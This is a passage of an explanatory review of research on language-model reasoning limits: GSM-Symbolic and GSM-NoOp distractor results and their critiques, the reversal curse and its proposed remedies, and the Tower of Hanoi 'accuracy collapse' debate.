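The other models may also have lost accuracy. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the altered problems, with an average drop of 5.3 points across the whole group, and a test with only 100 original problems will miss a real loss of five points more often than not. However, the many small drops are not independent evidence, because related models tend to make the same errors. ICLR Blogposts reports that when the critics reduced Apple's list to seven roughly independent models, the general decline was only just significant for the largest model of each family (p = 0.047) and not significant for the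 smallest (p = 0.078). All the models were also tested on the same 100 templates, so if the new numbers were harder to calculate with, every model would tend to lose a little for that reason alone.

### Larger numbers

The new numbers were larger. The original toy problem had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and requires an answer between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original problem.

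Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much accuracy falls when the numbers are larger. They measured how often two small models added numbers of various lengths correctly, then calculated the chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. Phi-3.5-mini would succeed 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original ones and 82.1% with Apple's ranges. The extra arithmetic errors alone would therefore lower its score by 4.5 points, compared with its total drop of 5.9 points in Apple's study. For Llama3-8b, the estimated loss was only 0.8 points. One template is weak evidence about a hundred templates, but it shows that choosing bigger numbers can be enough to lower a model's score.

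Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b wrote down and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. If a problem takes four calculations, these rates imply that the model gets all four right 95.7% of the time on the originals and 93.4% on the altered set. Arithmetic errors would then explain a little over two of the eight points it lost on the altered problems, a substantial share but not most of the drop.

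Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger throughout the altered set. They then scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy problem scores log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62, or about 5.1, and a version with 40, 60, 70 and 300 scores 7.7. When they added this score to the equation, the effect of the altered set was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models that had shown one.

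They also changed the eight solved examples in the prompt to see what would eliminate the drop. The clearest result for Phi-2 came from asking for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. The model scored 63.0 on the originals and 66.6 on the altered problems, so its 20-point drop disappeared when it no longer had to do the arithmetic itself. Phi-2 could usually choose the right operations for the altered problems.

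Two other models, Mathstral (a Mistral model trained for mathematics) and the base version of Gemma2-9b, dropped significantly only with Apple's original examples, and larger numbers could not fully account for it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two drops except patterns learned in training. They attribute the small Gemma-2b's drop to trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which thing, because the gap closed when the examples listed all the quantities first. This is less convincing, since the gap closed mainly because the score on the original questions fell from 19 to 12. Llama3-8b mostly stopped giving usable answers when the worded examples changed format, and it scored around 20% or below on both sets, so we can conclude very little from its gap disappearing under those formats.

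These diagnoses are guesses based on the models' behaviour, as their authors say. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded high-school problems and found drops of 9 to 11% in smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

### More clauses

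Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one, the solver must find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause that takes 25% off any bill over $10 changes it to $18.

These problems are harder, so a fall in scores proves little by itself. Apple's researchers based their argument on how the fall grew with each added clause. Gemma2-9b lost 11 points with the first extra clause and another 26 with the second, although each adds only about one step. They took this as a sign that the model was searching for familiar patterns, which becomes much harder as problems grow.

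Ivanova and colleagues reply that the chance of an arithmetic slip also builds up with every operation. It does, but it explains only a small part of the errors here. On the hardest version, 97.1% of Gemma2-9b's written calculations were correct. Even with six calculations per problem, arithmetic slips alone would leave it with a score of about 84%, but it scored 41.8%. A fixed chance of error per step also wouldn't produce losses that get larger as steps are added, because p^n, the chance of getting all n steps right, falls by less with each added step. The model must often have chosen the wrong operations.

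Still, the second clause may be harder than the first. The discount in the phone problem requires the solver to calculate the bill, compare it with a threshold and then reduce it. And the stronger models did not show the accelerating decline. GPT-4o lost seven points over the two extra clauses, and o1-preview scored slightly higher with both of them than with neither. If the accelerating decline is a sign of pattern matching, there is reason to think o1-preview was doing something else, which weakens a conclusion about language models in general.

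The growing spread of scores is even weaker evidence. As accuracy falls from near 100% towards 50%, chance alone makes scores vary more. For Gemma2-9b, chance would raise the standard deviation from 4.1 to 4.9 points, but it actually rose from 3.0 to 6.0. The critics have therefore explained why the spread grew, but not the full increase.

### The irrelevant sentence

The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to each problem. (A "no-op" is a programming instruction that does nothing.) In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The solver must work out how many he has in total.

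The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these problems, down from 94.9% without the distractors, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Phi-3-mini scored 18.0%, more than 65 points below its score on the full GSM8K test. Even o1-preview's drop is more than four standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Critics who found little in the study's other results reported in ICLR Blogposts that all 25 models did significantly worse with distractors, and called these the study's most interesting results.

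The obvious defence of the models is that subtracting the small kiwis is reasonable. People generally assume that a speaker has a reason for including a detail, and the word "but" suggests an exception. School problems strengthen the assumption because they seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need. The prompt strengthened it further, because every number in all eight of the standard solved examples is used in the calculation. A test-taker who had just read them could fairly suspect that the five was there for a purpose.

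Subtracting the small kiwis is still a poor reading of the question, which asks how many kiwis Oliver has, whatever their size. An answer of 185 requires an event the question doesn't mention, such as Oliver throwing the small ones away. At most, this defence establishes that the model made an understandable guess about what the examiner wanted. A careful solver would answer 190, perhaps mentioning the doubt.

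The paper's other examples include a clear error and an answer that the question's wording could excuse. In the first, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at current prices, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier. No sensible reading of the question supports that answer. In the second, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The donation doesn't change what they cost, so the answer is $60. But because the donation is worded as a condition, a reader might well think the question concerns only the food that is kept. Both o1 models answered $39, which is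 the difference for that food.

In an experiment that bears on this defence, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight solved examples with eight from GSM-NoOp itself, in which the solution ignores the irrelevant clause. If a model had subtracted the kiwis only because it assumed that every number mattered, these examples should have corrected the assumption. Llama3-8b did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In a second experiment, they gave the models eight solved versions of the same question without the distractor, so the models only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Some models again did no better, although others that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. These results count against the defence, at least for the small models that failed to learn from the examples.

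The most direct test would be to give people the same questions, but Apple's study reports no human scores. As a rough substitute, people who took GSM-Plus got 1.25% of the altered problems wrong, and distractors were one of its eight kinds of alteration. If each kind made up an equal share, people got at least 90% of the distractor problems right, even if all their mistakes were on those problems. So distractors as such don't mislead people nearly as often as Apple's misled GPT-4o. Apple's may have been more ambiguous, but nobody outside the company can check because Apple never released the set.

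### Testing the distractors again

In 2026, other researchers built a replacement for GSM-NoOp to find out how much of the drop came from ambiguity. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each of 1,000 altered problems, following the three examples in Apple's paper, and 945 of the distractors were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of these (12%) as irrelevant and the rest as ambiguous or relevant.

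On the full set, the drop Apple had reported reappeared almost exactly. On the 117, three models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) lost between 0 and 2 points, no more than chance would produce. GPT-4o's result matters most because the model had seemed unable to ignore an irrelevant sentence in Apple's study, but could ignore those in the 117.

Some of the rejected distractors were not just ambiguous but seemed to change the correct answer. One stated that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which on a natural reading changes the number of points. A model that took this into account would have been marked wrong for a correct answer. The distractors that passed the audit were not all trivial. One described a bulk discount for 50 or more anchors when the customer was buying fewer, and a model could easily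 apply the discount by mistake.

The result is weaker than it looks. A machine wrote these distractors, and Apple's may not have contained the same share of bad ones. The similar size of the drop suggests that they did, but two sets can be equally hard for different reasons. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting, it kept 36% of the distractors instead of 12%, and the two auditors agreed poorly (0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drop disappeared with either auditor, but both are language models. A language model may be more likely to label a sentence ambiguous if language models tend to use it, and the filter would then remove the cases on which models fail. People would have to do the sorting to rule this out. The test also had only 117 questions, so it would detect a loss of thirty points but could miss a true loss of three or four.

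Test-makers have tried to prevent ambiguity through instructions in their prompts. The prompt used to generate distractors for *Lost in the Noise* (2026) required the original correct answer to stay exactly the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was also told to avoid ambiguity, but GPT-5.5 still rejected most of what Claude wrote, so such instructions offer little protection unless the output is checked afterwards.

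Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, prepared their irrelevant clauses more carefully. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three for each template, and a person chose one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. Qu and Gomes also checked a random sample of the finished questions by hand. They wrote two kinds of harmless filler of about the same length as well. One repeated the distractor's numbers in a purely descriptive remark, and the other contained no digits.

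The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.0% with no added clause, 94.1% with filler containing no digits, 89.8% with filler containing numbers and 78.0% with the distractor. Extra length alone therefore did almost no harm. Filler with numbers lowered the score by about five points, although there was no reasonable case for using those numbers. The distractor lowered it by 17 points, and the smaller Gemma-2-9B lost 30. The distractor clauses were chosen to be tempting, so ambiguity may explain part of the difference between filler and distractor, but it can't explain the loss from neutral numbers.

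Qu and Gomes also examined the model's internal states to find where it goes wrong. Llama-3.3-70B processes text through 80 layers in sequence. They recorded the model's state at a given layer as it correctly solved a problem with filler, then copied that state over the question in a run where a distractor had made the model fail. Copying it at any point before layer 22 almost completely restored the model's support for the right answer, but by layer 36 copying had hardly any effect. Their other experiments indicate that the model selects which operations to perform in those layers, before it fills in the numbers and calculates. This suggests that the distractor disrupts the choice of operations rather than the arithmetic.

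They then identified 134 attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another, that pushed the model away from using the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of a random set of heads elsewhere in the model corrected 19%, so almost any disturbance could reverse some of the failures. When they switched off the 134 heads together with 163 others that pushed the model towards using the distractor, the model solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously got right, so the components that a distractor disrupts are also the ones the model needs when there is no distractor.

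This suggests that the model has an orderly method for solving word problems, and that an irrelevant sentence can divert it. But the experiment cannot show whether the diversion is a mistake, because a solver who sensibly decided that the small kiwis should not count would also choose different operations.

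## Why can a model know that A is B but not that B is A?

A language model that learns in training that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* may answer correctly when asked what she directed but fail when asked who directed the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (September 2023, presented at ICLR 2024). Researchers understand it better than most failures of language models. When the name comes first in the training text, learning to predict the next word strengthens the link from the name to the film but not the link from the film to the name.

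### Invented people

To test this, researchers need facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data. They can't check that for real facts without seeing all the data, so Berglund and colleagues invented some, including Barrington and her film. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small amount of new text. Every sentence put the name before the description for thirty of the invented people, and after it for another thirty. A third group of thirty appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in at least thirty wordings.

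When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0%. Descriptions are longer, so an exact match is harder. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0.1% for facts with the description first and 0.0% for those with the name first. Guessing at random among thirty names would have scored 3.3%.

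A model that scores zero might still have learned something, if the right name became more probable without becoming the most probable answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They trained each of four sizes of GPT-3 three times, and none of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. The right name was slightly less probable than the random one in eleven of them.

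Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero whatever they tried. It did so from 350 million parameters to 175 billion, in Meta's Llama-7b as well as GPT-3, and when they enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who published a few days later, found the same complete failure in models they trained from scratch on invented biographies. Their result addresses the objection that a short bout of fine-tuning is unlike the training in which models learn most of their facts.

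### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 1,573 of the parents (79%). When they asked it ten times to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity at least once for only 33% of them. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise.

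This is weaker evidence than the first experiment. The 33% covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named correctly, so the two percentages don't describe the same set of questions. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues tested the original Llama models, which had no such training. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child. In a post about the paper, the researchers noted that GPT-4 sometimes got the Cruise example right with a different prompt, and they expected more reliable failures for less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's. Most importantly, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences running from parent to celebrity are rarer, which would explain the result, but they call their conclusions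 from this test tentative.

### Reversing a fact in the prompt

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a statement about an invented person and three solved examples of the task, then asked for the same fact the other way round. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other, and the larger models scored 100% in both.

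It is therefore misleading to say that the models do not understand that "A is B" implies "B is A". The abstract of the paper's first version called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". The later abstract dropped the phrase and added that models can deduce the reverse of a fact in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports the change. In its controlled experiments, which separated the order of the training sentences from the meaning of the relation, the failure came from the order.

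Several commenters on Language Log's *The Reversal Curse* (2023) defended the models by pointing out that "is" often can't be reversed. Socrates is a man, but "man" doesn't mean Socrates. Others replied that this doesn't apply to the invented people in the experiment, because "the composer of" a named work picks out one person. The replies are right about the experiment, but the comments exposed a loose definition. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) defines the test more carefully. If a model learns that A stands in relation R to B, the reversed question must use the inverse relation, so "is the parent of" becomes "is the child of". Merely swapping A and B may produce a sentence that the original fact doesn't support.

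### What next-word training leaves out

A toy model shows why the order matters. Suppose that a model is a table of numbers W, with a row for everything it can read and a column for everything it can predict. After reading A, it gives B the probability

p(B | A) = exp W(A,B) / Σⱼ exp W(A,j).

Training on "A is B" raises log p(B | A) by changing each number in W in proportion to its effect on log p(B | A). That effect is 1 − p(B | A) for W(A,B), −p(j | A) for every other W(A,j) in row A, and zero for every number in row B. The probability of A after B depends only on row B, so it does not change however many times the model trains on "A is B".

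Real language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that uses the same parameters for many different words, so a change that helps in one direction could in principle help in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a simplified one-layer transformer and found that strengthening the weights from A to B generally does not strengthen those from B to A. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a similar result for their own model. Training it only on forward facts leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores exactly the same as every wrong one. Berglund and colleagues had measured the same pattern in GPT-3. The proofs cover models far simpler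 than GPT-3, but their agreement with that measurement is good evidence for the explanation.

A model could still overcome this by learning that people often state a fact in both orders, so "B is A" is more likely to appear somewhere if "A is B" does. It would then assign the reversed sentence a higher probability without ever having seen it. Berglund and colleagues included the third group of invented people to encourage this, but including them had no effect.

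### Remedies and their costs

Paraphrases are the simplest remedy, but they work only if some of them reverse the fact. The thirty wordings in the original experiment kept the name and description in the same order, and they didn't help. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports nearly identical accuracy in the two directions when the training data contains both orders. But somebody has to find the facts and write the reversed versions, which is impractical for trillions of words.

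Language models draw conclusions more flexibly from a prompt than from fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) used this difference by adding the inferences a model makes from material in its prompt to the training data, which improved what the model learned. The method takes extra computation, and wrong inferences would presumably go into the training data along with the right ones. Lampinen and Chaudhry also found that ordinary fine-tuning did generalize to reversals in some cases where the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge, so the reversal curse is not quite universal.

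Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once backwards, without writing any new sentences. Reversing the word order turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model then has trouble producing the name in its normal order. On a test with invented code names, this method scored 95.8% when the names had two words but 2.0% when they had five. Keeping each name intact while reversing the rest scored 100% at every length, compared with zero for standard training.

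Results with real knowledge were much more modest. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each. The standard model named the celebrity child of a given parent 0.9% of the time, and the model with reverse training 3.6%. In the easier direction, from celebrity to parent, the standard model did better, at 1.6% against 0.8%. This shows a drawback of reverse training, which takes twice the computation per text and so covers only half as much text when computation is fixed. Keeping names intact also requires a second program to detect them.

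Another approach, masked training, changes what the model has to predict. The developer hides some words in a sentence, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares this with ordinary next-word training. One version of masked training used BERT, an older Google model designed for filling in blanks. The other kept next-word prediction but put a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that the models answered correctly.

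| Facts | Next-word training | Filling in blanks | Next-word training after a masked copy | Either masking method, with A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The first row is especially strong evidence against the idea that models will learn reversal from examples. The training data contained 19,800 facts in both orders and 200 in one order only, and next-word training still failed on nearly all of the 200. The last column shows that masking works because it makes the model predict A from B. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A, accuracy fell to zero.

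Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple statistical classifier could not reliably identify whether a step from one fact's state led to its reverse or to some other fact. This suggests that the models store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact that they can read either way, although the test could have missed a more complicated link. With separate storage, editing a model to correct a fact may change the forward answer but not the reverse one, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

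According to the same paper, reversal failures persist in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. Jeon and colleagues find the reversal curse much weaker in these models, but argue that the usual explanation for this is incomplete. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A at the start of a sentence, which doesn't by itself explain why it could complete "B is ___".

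Ma and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They added sentences that link a name to itself, none of which stated a reversed fact. A Llama model with a billion parameters then answered a substantial share of the reversed questions correctly, though it still got many wrong. Because such a simple addition helps, the curse is unlikely to be a fixed limit of models that write from left to right.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the curse arises because transformers are bad at "binding", the cognitive science term for joining separate pieces of information into one concept. They suggest that a transformer's representations of a concept are inconsistent, so that its representation of Barrington when it reads the name may not match the one it needs when it has to predict the name. They also suggest that the representations are entangled, so that learning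 about one concept disturbs others. Their experiments supported both ideas. Wang and Sun then built a model using JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), a design that predicts internal representations of missing content instead of the words themselves. The model overcame the reversal curse without reversed data or access to later words, and special memory layers that kept concepts apart improved it further.

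This is closer to what critics of language models wanted, because the model generalizes instead of learning each fact twice. But it doesn't show that every language model needs the new design. Wang and Sun leave open how to build models that learn to bind concepts with less help from their designers.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models still show the gap on real facts, but it is much smaller than the celebrity test might suggest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The direct question asks for the bassist, who comes later in the Wikipedia text, and the reverse question asks for the band. A model counted as knowing a fact in a given direction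 only if it answered two wordings of the question correctly more than half the time.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse, counting only facts that it could complete when shown the original passage. All thirteen models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. The pattern remained when Calderon and colleagues included all the facts and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, it gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

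A fact on Wikipedia has probably appeared elsewhere in the training data, often in the other order, and a model trained on both orders doesn't need to reverse the fact. These results therefore don't mean that newer models learn facts differently. Gemma 3, a 2025 Google model included in the table's next-word results, still scored near zero on facts that appeared in its training in only one order.

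Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. Their main evidence is that on multiple-choice questions with four options, nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. A simpler explanation is that a model that sees Love and Money among the options can recall who played in it, which is the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches. This doesn't require a stored link from Paterson to the band. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list some bands and check each one.

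However, reasoning takes more computation, and Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models could access 10 to 20% of the facts only with reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out facts that a direct answer misses, but that if a model invents a false statement while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false.

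### Do people have a reversal curse?

Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. The post *The “Reversal Curse”: you still aren't antropomorphising enough* argues that the models' failure is the same ordinary asymmetry in associative memory and not evidence that they lack logic. Berglund and colleagues had already made the comparison, citing psychological studies in which people recalled material less well backwards than forwards, and research suggesting that other primates often fail to reverse what they have learned in one order.

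Berglund and colleagues reply that the effect differs in size. People find backward recall harder, but GPT-3 showed no trace of the reversed fact, and the researchers know of no human effect as stark. They also give the example that anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say who the first woman in space was. Golovneva and colleagues go further and call such reversal elementary to human intelligence, since a child can learn the rule from a few examples.

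The Tereshkova example may not be a fair comparison between people and models. Someone who has just read the sentence still has it in mind, much as a model has a sentence in its prompt, and models can also reverse a fact in their prompt. A person can also think the fact over while reading it, and so practise both directions, whereas the model in the experiment only predicted the next word. A fairer test would teach people invented facts in one order, wait some weeks, and then test each direction on a separate group, so that answering one question couldn't reveal the answer to the other. Berglund and colleagues did not run such a test. People would surely do better than 0%, but perhaps not by as much as the example implies, especially when the cue is an obscure name such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's.

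The comparison with human forgetfulness is closer for recent models. A nine-point gap looks much more like forgetfulness than a fall from 96.7% to 0.1% does. Calderon and colleagues compare facts GPT-5 can recall only after reasoning to words on the tip of the tongue, without claiming that the underlying processes are alike. An exact human parallel would undermine the argument that the failure proves models cannot reason, but it would not make the failure harmless.

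### The curse and rising scores

Language Log presented the reversal curse as one of the clearest arguments against the idea that making language models larger will solve every problem. The argument had good evidence behind it, since a 500-fold increase in the size of GPT-3 did not improve its performance on reversed facts. After standard training failed on their simplest test, Golovneva and colleagues also doubted that scale alone would fix the problem.

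Scores on nearly every widely used benchmark still rose during the same years. This is consistent with the curse, which affects only questions that depend on a fact stored in the opposite order. If these questions make up a share s of a benchmark, failing all of them lowers the score by at most s, and scores on the other questions can improve as fast as before. In math word problems s is close to zero, because the prompt contains the facts. In general-knowledge tests it is probably small, because well-known facts usually appear in both orders in the training data. The failure was specific, reproducible and eventually well explained, but it was almost invisible in average scores, and revealing it would have required a benchmark that tested obscure facts in reverse.

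## Do reasoning models collapse when puzzles grow?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models solve small logic puzzles but fail almost completely once the puzzles pass a certain size. They called this an accuracy collapse. Critics found that some of the largest puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. Apple dropped those puzzles from a revised version of the study, but the models had also failed on smaller ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the models failed because they reason badly, because small errors add up over a long procedure, or because they stopped carrying out every step.

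### Four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles because earlier tests on contest mathematics had given an ambiguous result. Those tests compared models with and without written reasoning, and equalized total computation by letting the models without reasoning make more attempts. Both did about equally well on an older set of competition problems, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024 and had a larger advantage on AIME 2025. Either the newer problems needed more reasoning, or fewer of them had leaked into the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which suggests leakage, but the scores alone could not show which explanation was right.

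A puzzle can grow without any change in its rules, and a program can check every move. The team, from the same Apple group that produced GSM-Symbolic, chose four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
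| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one in a given order, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks, earlier for some models |

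The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each pair shared the same underlying model, but only one of the two wrote out long reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini was tested only for final accuracy, because OpenAI does not show its models' full reasoning. Each model produced 25 answers for every puzzle at every size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Any valid solution counted, even if it was not the shortest, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

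### Results as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used far fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even with extra attempts.

In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved almost every five-disk puzzle and almost no eight-disk puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. In River Crossing, the reasoning models mostly failed with only three pairs, and they made illegal crossings as early as the fourth move.

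Shojaee and colleagues were more surprised by how the length of the models' reasoning changed. At first, the models wrote more as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though most were far below the token limit. The decline in length was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The team also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's written reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong answers first and reached the right one late. Past the point of collapse, it found no right answers. In one example, Claude solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six more times.

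Finally, the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt. They reasoned that the model then only had to carry out the steps, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Was there room for the answer?

The objection about length applies most strongly to the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the solution. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes some 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. A model limited to 64,000 tokens therefore cannot write out a correct answer for more than twelve disks. The first version of the study tested puzzles well above that size. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, partly repeated the experiment and pointed out in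 *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that none of the models had room for a correct answer at 15 or 20 disks.

The estimate of ten tokens comes from Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that spread widely as a refutation of Apple's study. Alex Lawsen produced it with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that it was a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's admission that it was "intended as obvious satire". One serious error was the assumption that a model would rewrite the complete list of moves at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, suspiciously close to the observed collapse. A later version drops this assumption, moves the limit to twelve or thirteen disks and concedes that accuracy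 collapsed well before it. The comment is therefore poor evidence that length caused the collapse, but its complaint about impossible river crossings is correct, and Chan made the same point in earnest.

In the revised study, Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks. They also responded to the objection that models ran out of room by noting that the errors came early in the answer. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. This answers the objection for eight disks, where the collapse happened, but is less convincing for twelve. The prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves in both their reasoning and their final answer, and two copies of a twelve-disk solution take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. In practice, the models did not follow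 that instruction on large puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed their moves did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. Most of these runs contained no illegal moves, but the disks went back and forth without reaching the goal.

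The experiment covered only one model, with ten trials per size, but it is good evidence against the simple explanation that models fail because solutions are long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go further and attribute the failure to the complexity of the puzzle itself. That doesn't follow, because even when a solution is split into short requests, one bad move in any request still ruins the run.

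### How slips add up

As with the arithmetic steps in a word problem, if a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of getting all n moves right is p^n. The table gives this chance for different values of p.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 15 disks (32,767) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | almost none |
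| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | almost none |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would score very well on most benchmarks, but it would almost certainly never solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. A small, steady error rate can produce this collapse without any change in the model's grasp of the puzzle between eight disks and fifteen, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and the scoring allows no mistakes.

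Part of Apple's data fits this model. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate with eight disks implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it would succeed 3% of the time with nine disks, and all 25 attempts would fail more than 40% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's drop to zero at nine disks therefore needs no special explanation.

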